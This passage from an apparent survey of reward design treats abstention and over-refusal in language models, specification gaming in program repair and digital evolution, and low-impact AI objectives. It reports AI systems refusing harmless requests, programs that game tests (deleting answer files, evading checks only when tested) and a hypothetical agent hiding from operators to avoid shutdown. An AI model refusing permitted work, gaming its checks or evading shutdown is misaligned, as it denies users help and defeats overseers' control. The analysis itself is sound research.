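GRPO reinforces abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in a group, because the group's average reward is then below zero. In a group with one right answer, six wrong ones and one abstention, the average is −0.625. The right answer's advantage is +2.33, the abstention's is +0.90, and each wrong answer's is −0.54. Wei and colleagues write that every group with a right answer discourages abstention, but that is true only if right answers outnumber wrong ones.

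The table gives percentages for models answering from memory. MuSiQue is a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, CRAG | none | 40.1 | 44.5 | 15.4 |
| Same | abstaining scored as wrong | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 |
| Same | three-valued | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CRAG | none | 30.6 | 48.1 | 21.3 |
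| Same | three-valued | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MuSiQue | none | 7.9 | 76.7 | 15.4 |
| Same | three-valued | 3.6 | 5.3 | 91.1 |

On CRAG, the Llama model gave 1.4 points fewer right answers and 28.2 points fewer wrong ones. On MuSiQue, the Qwen model abstained from nine questions in ten. Even so, its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones, so it would have earned a slightly higher reward by never answering.

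Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining, using the Llama model with access to retrieved documents. If abstaining earns a reward of a, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds (1 + a)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
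| 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 cut right answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong ones by 3.6. About 63 per cent of the lost answers were right, which fits the rule, since the model should drop answers in which its confidence is between 50 and 75 per cent. Wei and colleagues call the result excessive abstention, but the reward encouraged it. Their test score also gives nothing for abstaining, which favours the model trained with no reward for it. If each abstention earns half a point, the more cautious model scores 51.6 per 100 questions and the other 49.2.

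### The abstention trap

The same reward can also make training fail. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to train the same two models on factual questions from NQ. The Llama model's accuracy dropped early in training at all three batch sizes they tried. With the smallest, 64, the model soon abstained on every question. All its rewards were then equal, so GRPO had no learning signal and the model kept abstaining.

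Before training, the Llama model got 38.7 per cent of the questions right and 55.3 per cent wrong, for a score of −16.6 per 100 questions. Abstaining on every question raised the score to 0, just as staying in the dock improved the wandering vacuum cleaner's score. But a much better policy was available, since a model trained on the same reward scored 23.4 in Gao and colleagues' main comparison.

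They trace the trap to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions, which were common early in training. In these groups, abstaining always scores higher than answering wrongly, so training reinforces it. Lowering the penalty for wrong answers doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the change, just as it cancels the weight of a length penalty.

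KARL bases the reward for abstaining on the other answers in the group. If any of them is right, abstaining loses a point, as a wrong answer does. If none is right, abstaining earns a point. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so a group without a right answer to one of those questions has no effect on training. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for every question.

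| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% | −21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

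The last column is the score under the three-valued reward. KARL's Llama model scores higher despite training on a different reward, so the ordinary run had missed a better policy. With Qwen the order reverses, and the higher-scoring model abstains 83 per cent of the time. A designer who finds that rate unacceptable doesn't really believe that the penalty for a wrong answer should equal the reward for a right one.

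KARL has its own bias, because it counts a question as known even if the model got it right only once, by luck. It can also teach a model to abstain too little. When Gao and colleagues used the simple reward for every question in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage couldn't reverse this, because the model no longer produced any abstentions to reward.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an even more generous reward, which gives a full point for either a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and nothing for a wrong answer. A model can therefore get the highest possible score by abstaining from every question. Yet Qwen3-8B, trained this way, abstained from only 55.2 per cent of the questions on one test and 27.5 per cent on another, and its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. The paper's explanation is that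 keeping confident answers and dropping doubtful ones raises the reward with the least change to the model. If so, the model still answers questions only because training stopped well short of the optimum, and longer or stronger training might make it abstain more.

A model can learn to abstain heavily without any penalty. R-Tuning, one of Wei and colleagues' comparison methods, trains a model to imitate the answer "I don't know" on questions it got wrong in all of 256 attempts. After this training on factual questions, the model abstained from 91.3 per cent of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K and solved 2.4 per cent. Before the training, it had solved 83.0 per cent. With the three-valued reward, the model solved 84.6 per cent and abstained from 2.7 per cent.

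### Precise answers that claim less

A model writing a long answer can avoid errors by leaving things out. Suppose the reward is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true. An answer with one true claim scores 1, while an answer with 50 claims, 45 of them true, scores 0.9. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by stating only the fact it is surest of.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, report that rewarding factuality alone taught a model to write much shorter, less detailed answers. Their published comparison shows something different. The reward they tested was

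F/(T + 1) + w₁ log(1 + F) + w₂B,

where T is the number of claims, F the number that a web search supports, and B is 1 if another language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. The table gives averages over six tests for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the answers to the original model's.

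| Training reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (w₁ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (w₂ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (w₁ = 0.01, w₂ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
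| All three (w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision alone, the model made fewer claims in total but more supported ones. The "+ 1" in the formula may be the reason. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also limits a single true claim to a score of 0.5, while 45 true claims out of 50 score 0.88. An extra claim raises the score, on average, if its chance of being true is greater than the current score, F/(T + 1). A model with 30 supported claims out of 40 should therefore leave out any claim it is less than about 73 per cent sure of, but cutting its answer to one fact would lower its score.

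The model instead gained points by adding facts that were off the subject. When asked who Leon Wildes is, an early version replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed true facts about immigration law. The detail term made this worse, and the relevance term corrected it. Chen and colleagues left the detail term out of their main model. Some of the differences in the table may be due to chance. When w₁ is 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, which seems too little to have caused the increase.

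A simpler experiment did produce less detailed answers. Chen and colleagues had the model write ten answers to each question and trained it to imitate the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9 per cent, but the number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5. GPT-4o still preferred these answers slightly more than half the time, so a test of general helpfulness would have missed the loss of detail. Another of their methods trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The more factual answer tends to be shorter, so they used only pairs of similar length to guard against the same effect.

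All these measurements come from automatic checks, with no human review. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also adds a general quality score to its factual reward, but its penalty on long answers could bring back the pressure to omit things.

### Refusing harmless requests

The abstention rule also applies when a request might be harmful. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and helping with a harmful request loses 99. The model should then answer only if it estimates a more than 99 per cent chance that the request is harmless. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a harmless question about stopping a computer program. A model that relies on vocabulary might put the chance at only 97 per cent and refuse. Researchers call this *over-refusal*. According to the paper, stronger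 safety training can increase both over-refusal and refusals of harmful requests.

Adding a penalty for refusing harmless requests lowers the threshold less than one might expect. If such a refusal loses 1 point, the threshold falls from 99 to about 98 per cent, so the model still refuses. A loss of 5 points would bring it down to about 94 per cent. The penalty is more useful for teaching the model to recognise harmless requests. The developer knows which requests are harmless during training, and a model that learns to tell them apart can answer them without taking more risk with the others.

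A developer can also reward safe alternatives, such as general advice that helps an honest user but is of little use to a criminal. If the model gets even a small reward for these on every request, refusing everything is no longer its best policy. But the model could then give everyone vague advice. Whether that counts as an improvement depends on how the grader defines a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) grades a reply as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information.

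*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages two scores to get the training reward on harmless requests. One language model checks for direct refusals such as "I'm sorry, I can't do that", and a separate reward model rates how helpful the answer is. The paper uses both partly because a vague reply would pass the refusal check, so only the helpfulness score discourages it.

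Older models often refused some harmless tasks. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) asked models to judge whether texts were offensive. When the prompt didn't require an answer, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 refused 61 per cent of the time and the 13-billion-parameter version refused 74 per cent of the time. Llama 3 refused 55 per cent of the time and Gemma 2 about 40 per cent. Stricter prompts lowered these rates, and the models refused far less when asked whether one sentence follows from another, so the figures don't show how often the models refuse in general.

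The form of refusals has changed too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason and found that 72 per cent were identical. Newer models vary their wording and explain themselves more, so a test that searches for stock phrases will miss more of their refusals.

### What released assistants do

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections and found the classic over-refusal tests "close to saturated", meaning they had little left to measure. But the researchers also built a set of 60 new requests, each of which Claude Opus 5 refused at least once in four attempts. They chose these requests because the model refused them, so the set can't show how common refusals are.

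In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested assistants on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The assistants mostly said too much. The percentages for the first four models in the table are derived from published scores and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |
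| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

The researchers then stated the scoring rule in the prompt for the first four models. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro improved by 0.03 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.07. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero even with the rule stated, so they would have done better by never answering. A model that could accurately judge how likely it was to be right could have scored above zero by answering only the questions it was sure of.

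Having the model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed raised GPT-5's score further, from 0.18 to 0.30 at a penalty of 1. Under ordinary scoring without a stated rule, the same check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49 to 42 per cent, so a developer who competes on accuracy might not adopt it.

GPT-5-mini did better to abstain than to guess if a wrong answer lost more than roughly 0.1 points, although it looks like the most extreme case of doing too little because it left almost two-thirds of the questions unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues told it that only correct answers would earn credit, it left just 1.5 per cent unanswered. Its accuracy rose from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent, but its errors rose from 20.8 to 76.7 per cent, so only about 9 per cent of the extra answers were right. Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini looked better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, even though it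 made almost four times as many errors.

These tests can't show which part of training made a model cautious. GPT-5-mini's abstentions might come from a penalty for errors, from imitating examples of "I don't know", as in R-Tuning, or from something else. OpenAI may also have intended them. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 uses a score that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, so abstaining is the better choice when the model is less than 50 per cent confident.

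Refusals are even harder to trace to a particular penalty. Some come from a separate filter that blocks the conversation regardless of what the model would have written, and *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* counts these blocks separately. Even when the model itself refuses, its developer may have accepted some needless refusals in order to prevent dangerous answers. To find out whether a penalty is responsible, someone would have to retrain the model without it, which usually only the developer can do.

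## Trivial designs and other case reports

Some programs search for a design instead of a way to act. They generate robot bodies, neural network layouts or corrected versions of faulty software, and keep the candidates that score best. If an empty or very small candidate scores well, the search can settle on it.

Many of the best-known examples come from *digital evolution*, in which a program copies candidate designs with random changes, scores each copy with a *fitness function*, and breeds the next generation from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of such experiments from the researchers who ran them.

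### Repairs that remove the problem

GenProg is a digital evolution program that repairs software. It starts with a faulty program, some tests that the program passes and at least one that it fails because of the bug. It then makes random changes to the code and favours versions that pass more tests.

In a trial by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. The tests would have caught this if they had also checked that the output contained every input item.

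The story goes back to a slide in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, a keynote talk by Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators. The slide gives the test, the "fix" and the remark that more tests produce a better repair, but not the code or the number of runs. Lehman and colleagues repeat the story with Weimer as a co-author, so the account is first-hand, though it lacks detail.

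Another slide describes a web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as completed forms. None of the five ordinary tests used POST, so GenProg closed the hole by removing POST handling. When the researchers added a sixth test that did use it, GenProg produced a good repair. This case is more informative than the sorting one because the added test changed the result, which shows that the missing test was the cause.

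In a third case, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and output nothing, which counted as a match. Lehman and colleagues add that once the file was gone, every other candidate also got a perfect score. They cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer's *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code* (2010), which doesn't mention the incident. It reports only that some candidates ignored commands to stop, and that the researchers left out two programs because their test set-up couldn't contain badly behaved versions. The earliest account is again in Weimer's slides.

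GenProg also produced programs that slept forever. The researchers had capped processor time to catch infinite loops, but a sleeping program uses none. Neither account reports whether these programs passed any other tests, so they evaded the limit but may not have scored well. In other runs, GenProg's repair made the program crash every time. Two pieces of testing software interpreted error codes differently, so they recorded the crash as a pass.

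Weimer suggests checking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass each test. An empty program passes tests such as "finishes within 10 seconds" and "does not print this error message". This amounts to scoring the null policy before training starts, and it takes only a few minutes.

*Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, the 2009 GenProg paper by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, already described the danger of trivial repairs. Its example is a program that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b, but fails when a is zero. A version that just prints b and exits passes the failing test, since b is the right answer in that case. It gives wrong answers for most other pairs of numbers, so the ordinary tests are needed to rule it out.

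Automatic repairs, including those written by language models, are still usually judged by tests, so the same loopholes remain. Using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason makes them substantially more likely to exploit flaws in a task's specification, and precautions at the time of use reduce this but do not eliminate it. Tests of speed or size are especially easy to exploit if nothing checks the output, because a function is fastest when it returns immediately and a program is smallest when it has no features.

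### Towers, sleepers and very small solutions

Peter Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that jump, scoring each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by how far their lowest block rose from the ground. A motionless tower scores nothing on this measure, but evolution produced creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy top, which tipped over and swung their lowest block into the air instead of jumping.

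Charles Ofria used something close to a penalty on ability in an experiment with self-copying programs. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so after each mutation the system tested the new program separately and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The test always used the same inputs, and programs evolved that passed by not copying when they received those inputs, then copied quickly everywhere else. When Ofria varied the inputs, programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that speed up copying, which gave them a chance of passing. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each family line during the experiment itself.

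A fault in a simulator can also give small designs an advantage. One simulator of soft robots used coarser time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Evolution produced bodies of only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The software then pushed them out, so they moved without propelling themselves. The researchers raised the minimum body size and corrected the physics.

But a very small solution may be a good one. Babak Hodjat used evolution to find rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects one of several input signals and passes it on. The winning set seemed to have too few rules to work, so Hodjat's team tested it on every possible input, and it was right every time. It could use so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software applied them. In another experiment, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the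 best had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could succeed by reversing its last result. Putting the objects in random order removed the shortcut.

Both solutions looked suspiciously small, and they couldn't be told apart by their scores. Hodjat could check every case because a multiplexer has a limited number of inputs. For most designs, the best available check is to change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the objects, and see whether the score drops.

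### What a collection of stories can establish

These stories, like other case reports, can show that a loophole exists but not how often it causes trouble. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes after receiving 90 submissions, and call them a "greatest hits" collection. They conclude that surprises are common in digital evolution, but leave it to future work to survey how often researchers encounter them.

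Published papers can mislead in the other direction, because researchers usually fix a faulty test and report only the final experiment. In 2010, Schulte and colleagues warned that a repair could damage untested features, "although that has not been a problem in practice". Three years later, Weimer, a co-author, said that GenProg had removed the web server's POST feature on its first day. That was an earlier version of GenProg, so the two statements don't strictly conflict, but someone who read only the 2010 paper would have thought the risk was hypothetical.

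Repetition also makes stories look better supported than they are. *Specification Gaming Examples* is a copy of the list that Krakovna and colleagues described in 2020, with a column for original sources. Its entries on the empty list and the deleted file both lead back to Weimer's slides, so finding them in two collections doesn't mean that two groups observed them.

The sources in that column vary a lot. A program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing comes from a 2013 paper, and a Go program that learned to pass on every turn comes from the slides of a talk. A robot vacuum cleaner that drove backwards because it had no rear bump sensors comes from a tweet. Another entry describes Eurisko, a program that won a war-fleet design contest by spending its budget on a huge number of ships that couldn't move or defend themselves. That entry credits its source article to Lenat in 1983, but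 another credits an article with the same title to Johnson in 1984.

In a more systematic study of program repair, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran GenProg and a second repair program on 998 bugs and looked for patches that passed the tests used to create them but broke other features.

### Small networks that win on speed

*Neural architecture search* provides better measurements of the tendency towards small designs. A program proposes layouts for a neural network, trains each one briefly and scores it. For a phone, the designer wants a network that is accurate but also has low *latency* (the time it takes to process one image).

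*MnasNet* (2018) describes a search that uses the score

accuracy × (latency/target)^w,

where w is a negative number, so that faster networks score higher. Its designers chose w from a rule of thumb that doubling the latency raises accuracy by about 5 per cent in relative terms. Two networks on that trade-off should score about the same, so 1.05 × 2^w should equal 1, which gives w ≈ −0.07.

The table applies the formula, with the target of 75 milliseconds, to two real networks and an imaginary one. The second network is a copy of the first with 35 per cent as many channels in each layer. The imaginary network guesses at random among the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet photograph collection and takes 0.1 milliseconds.

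| Network | Accuracy (%) | Latency (ms) | Score at w = −0.07 | w = −0.13 | w = −0.2 | w = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MnasNet-A1 | 75.2 | 78 | 75.0 | 74.8 | 74.6 | 72.3 |
| Reduced copy | 64.1 | 22.8 | 69.7 | 74.8 | 81.3 | 210.9 |
| Random guessing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 75.0 |

With w at −0.07, the accurate network wins easily. The two real networks tie at about −0.13, and below that the weaker one wins. At −1, even random guessing beats the accurate network. The actual search couldn't have produced a network that guesses at random, because it considered only moderate variations on an existing network.

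The reduced copy can be a reasonable design for some purposes. Some video applications need an answer within 25 milliseconds, and the accurate network is too slow for them. When the designers set a target of 22 milliseconds and searched again, they found a network with 66.0 per cent accuracy at 23.2 milliseconds, which is more accurate than the reduced copy at almost the same speed.

The designers also tried a version of the reward that counts speed only when a network's latency exceeds the target. A network that meets the target gets its accuracy as its score, and a slower one gets its accuracy multiplied by target/latency. This works like the budgets discussed earlier, yet the search still favoured networks that were faster than necessary.

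Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, explain why a search can settle on networks that are faster than the target. The search program learns probabilities for each design choice instead of selecting one design, so some of its proposals are slower than the target. Suppose the target is 85 milliseconds and accuracy is about 75 per cent. A proposal that runs 10 milliseconds over loses about 8 points, while one that runs 10 milliseconds under gives up only about 0.7 points of accuracy, by the rule of thumb above. The search therefore scores better on average by aiming below the target. In their experiments, a strong penalty led to networks that took about 75 milliseconds when the target was closer to 85.

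Their method, TuNAS, uses a different score:

accuracy + β × |latency/target − 1|,

where β is negative. The vertical bars make the difference positive, so a network loses points for being too fast as well as too slow. If β is −0.1, a network that takes half the target time loses 5 percentage points. However large the penalty, it can't make a tiny network win, because a network that hits the target pays nothing.

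Bender and colleagues ran five searches with each score, aiming for a latency of 84 milliseconds. MnasNet's score produced networks that averaged 79.5 milliseconds, with a spread of 3.3, while the new score's networks averaged 84.1, with a spread of 0.4. Test accuracy was 74.8 per cent with MnasNet's score and 75.0 with the new one, a difference within the variation between runs. The main gain was control over latency. With MnasNet's score, the team had to try seven values of w to get near a chosen target, so the new score reduced the computation needed for searching to a seventh.

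The new score penalizes unused time, on the assumption that a slower network is usually more accurate. That makes sense for a camera that must process each frame by a deadline, but less sense when the designer also wants to save battery power, because an equally accurate but faster network would score lower. None of the networks in either set of experiments became useless. The measured harm was a few milliseconds of unused time and the need to repeat searches.

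### Structures and bodies made from less material

An engineer who asks a computer for the lightest possible structure must also say what it has to hold up. Suppose a steel rod 2 metres long must carry a load F, and the stress in the steel may not exceed a limit s. The rod's cross-section must be at least F/s, so its smallest possible mass is

density × length × F/s.

For a load of 10,000 newtons, roughly the weight of a small car, and a limit of 200 newtons per square millimetre, the cross-section is 50 square millimetres and the rod weighs about 0.8 kilograms. If the engineer leaves out the load, F is zero and the best rod has no material. A penalty for failing to carry the load may not prevent this. If a design loses 1 point per kilogram and 0.5 points for dropping the load, having no rod still scores best.

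In another case that Lehman and colleagues collected, Peter Bentley evolved table designs using fitness functions that included the load from the start. They rewarded a flat top, a mass light enough to carry, and the ability to stay upright with a weight on top. Professional designers had told Bentley that a computer couldn't invent even a table, but the search found several working designs, including one with four legs and one with a small, heavy base. A table built from one of the designs was still in use almost two decades later.

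Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, trained a simulated two-legged walker to change its own legs while it learned to walk. In some runs, Ha rewarded small legs by multiplying the walking reward by

1 + log(original leg area/new leg area).

The table shows one run of each kind. The last column applies this formula, with natural logarithms, to every body.

| Ground and training | Leg area | Walking score | Score with bonus |
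|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, original legs | 100% | 347 | 347 |
| Easy, learned legs | 33% | 359 | about 760 |
| Easy, bonus for small legs | 8% | 323 | about 1,140 |
| Obstacles, original legs | 100% | 313 | 313 |
| Obstacles, learned legs | 95% | 335 | about 350 |
| Obstacles, bonus for small legs | 27% | 312 | about 720 |

The walker with the smallest legs still scored above the 300 points needed to solve the easy task, but its scores varied much more between attempts than the original's. Over obstacles, the bonus produced thin legs that were still long enough to get across, and the walker scored about the same as with its original legs. Across ten runs with the bonus, scores averaged 330 on easy ground and 312 over obstacles, and no run produced a walker that stopped attempting the task.

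The form of the bonus helps explain this. It multiplies the walking score, like the multiplied rewards for conciseness and tool use, so giving up earns nothing. The bonus is also logarithmic, so it grows slowly as the legs shrink. If the walker with 8 per cent of the original leg area lost half its walking score, its legs would have to shrink to about 0.2 per cent of the original area to make up for it.

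Ha also kept every leg dimension within 75 per cent of its original value. On easy ground, most dimensions ended near the lower limit, so the limit, more than the difficulty of walking, probably stopped the legs from shrinking further. Ha warns that unrealistic designs may appear without such limits. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists one such design from the same project, in which the legs became extremely long and the walker reached its goal by falling forward.

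## Low-impact and conservative objectives

Some researchers deliberately write objectives that use inaction as the point of comparison. They want an agent to do little beyond its task because designers can't list every possible harm. A robot told to carry a box across a room, for example, may break a vase because nobody mentioned vases. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) sums up the aim as adding "do nothing else" to the task.

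### A penalty on changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a very powerful AI with a simple goal such as making paperclips or filtering spam. They give it the objective

U = u − μR,

where u measures success at the task, R measures the AI's impact on the world and μ is the penalty weight. They put an upper limit on u that the AI can easily come close to, so that it has little to gain from drastic measures. R has no limit.

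They measure impact against a world in which the AI never came on. Suppose the signal that activates the AI runs through a wire with a tiny chance of failing. The impact measure R compares the likely futures with and without the signal arriving. In one version, billions of unrelated quantities describe the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest change that the AI's activation makes to the probability of any combination of their values. An AI that took over the world would disturb many of these quantities. Effects that nobody could predict hardly count. For example, if the AI cooks breakfast for a capricious voter who then decides a close election, the probability of each result beforehand was almost the same with or without the AI.

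With a very large μ, the AI does nothing. Designers could gradually lower μ until the AI becomes useful, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next one might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. By the ratio test for idleness, the first action to score better than doing nothing as μ falls is the one with the most task success per unit of impact, so this would happen if that action were dangerous.

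| Action | u | R | Beats doing nothing when μ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest help that few people notice | 0.8 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Modest help that changes what many people do | 0.8 | 900 | 0.0009 |
| Drastic action | 1 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

If few people notice the modest help, it scores best over a wide range, from μ = 0.4 down to about 0.0002. But news that the AI had done anything might affect economic policy or the future of AI research. In that case, as μ falls, the drastic action becomes worthwhile before the modest help does, and no value of μ produces modest help. If the u of the widely noticed help is raised to 0.95, there is a narrow safe range, between about 0.0011 and 0.0005, so it matters that the AI can get close to the upper limit of u without drastic action.

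Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to permit particular effects. The simplest is to leave the AI's messages out of R. This blocks other routes to influence, but a message from a powerful AI can itself be dangerous. A second method uses an outcome that could have happened anyway. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and if the AI is off, a stock is chosen at random instead. R then compares only futures in which the chosen stock performs best. A random choice would pick the best stock one time in a thousand, so a world where this happens isn't unusual, and the AI can make it likely without being penalised.

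Their third method handles a task that requires a large effect, such as aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid. A single low-impact AI would refuse, because saving the Earth changes a great deal. So one AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each one's objective counts only worlds in which the other is off. In those worlds the laser misses, so giving the right coordinate has little impact. The method fails if the AIs can see that both are running.

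### Measuring what an action rules out

Nobody can compute R for the real world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines a version for gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β × d(s, s′), where s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β is the penalty's weight.

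Their measure starts from how easily the agent can get from one state x to another state y:

reach(x, y) = the highest average of γ^N that any policy can achieve,

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. If γ is 1, this is simply the best chance of ever getting there.

One could define the deviation as 1 − reach(s, s′), the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But an agent that has broken one vase can never return, so it already pays the maximum and loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* counts how many states have become harder to reach:

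d(s, s′) = average over all states x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

Suppose a room contains two vases and γ is 1. There are four possible states, and an agent that has broken nothing can reach all of them. After it breaks one vase it can reach two, so d is 0.5. After it breaks both it can reach only one, so d is 0.75. The second vase therefore adds half as much as the first, and in a room with ten vases the tenth would add less than 0.001. The measure does distinguish one broken vase from two, but the agent has less reason to avoid each further break. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which would reduce this problem if someone could supply the weights.

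Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its real task. Let Q_i(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one step. Then

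penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅),

and the agent trains on

task reward − λ × penalty/scale.

Breaking a machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including ones the designer forgot to specify. The auxiliary goals can therefore be chosen at random. In one test, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging a crate in a corner.

The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for becoming more capable as well as less. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off could keep its options open by hiding from them, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that.

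### The threshold again

Suppose a workshop robot can either do nothing or earn 1 point by carefully carrying a box across the room. It has two auxiliary goals.

| Action | Task reward | Value of goal 1 | Value of goal 2 | Penalty/scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Carry the box carefully | 1 | 9 | 11 | 2/20 = 0.1 |

Carrying the box scores 1 − 0.1λ, which is 0.5 at λ = 5 and −0.2 at λ = 12, so the robot carries the box when λ is 5 and stands still when λ is 12. The robot switches at λ = 10, the ratio of reward to penalty, as the warehouse robot did with its bumps.

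In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, the threshold is always λ = 1. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The penalty before division therefore equals the scale, so finishing scores 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. Because the penalty is divided by the scale, the designer knows this threshold beforehand. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes effective. That works if the careful way of doing the task becomes worthwhile before the careless one, as it did in their tests. Armstrong and Levinstein's warning applies if the careless way becomes worthwhile first.

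Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a general version. Their agent has a designated safe action in every state, and several overseers, such as weaker AI systems, score each option. The penalty is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and for the safe one. The threshold is again the largest ratio of gain to penalty, here taken over every state, and when the penalty weight is above it, the agent always takes the safe action. The proof requires a finite number of states and some penalty on every alternative. Overman and Bayati want this result because a high enough weight prevents all harm, provided the safe action is harmless. But when the safe action is to do nothing, that weight also makes the agent do nothing in every state.

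### Baselines that cause interference

A badly chosen baseline can make an agent do more, not less. Researchers have tried three baselines:

- the *starting state*, which is the world as the agent found it;
- *inaction*, the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted;
- *stepwise inaction*, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing in the last step only.

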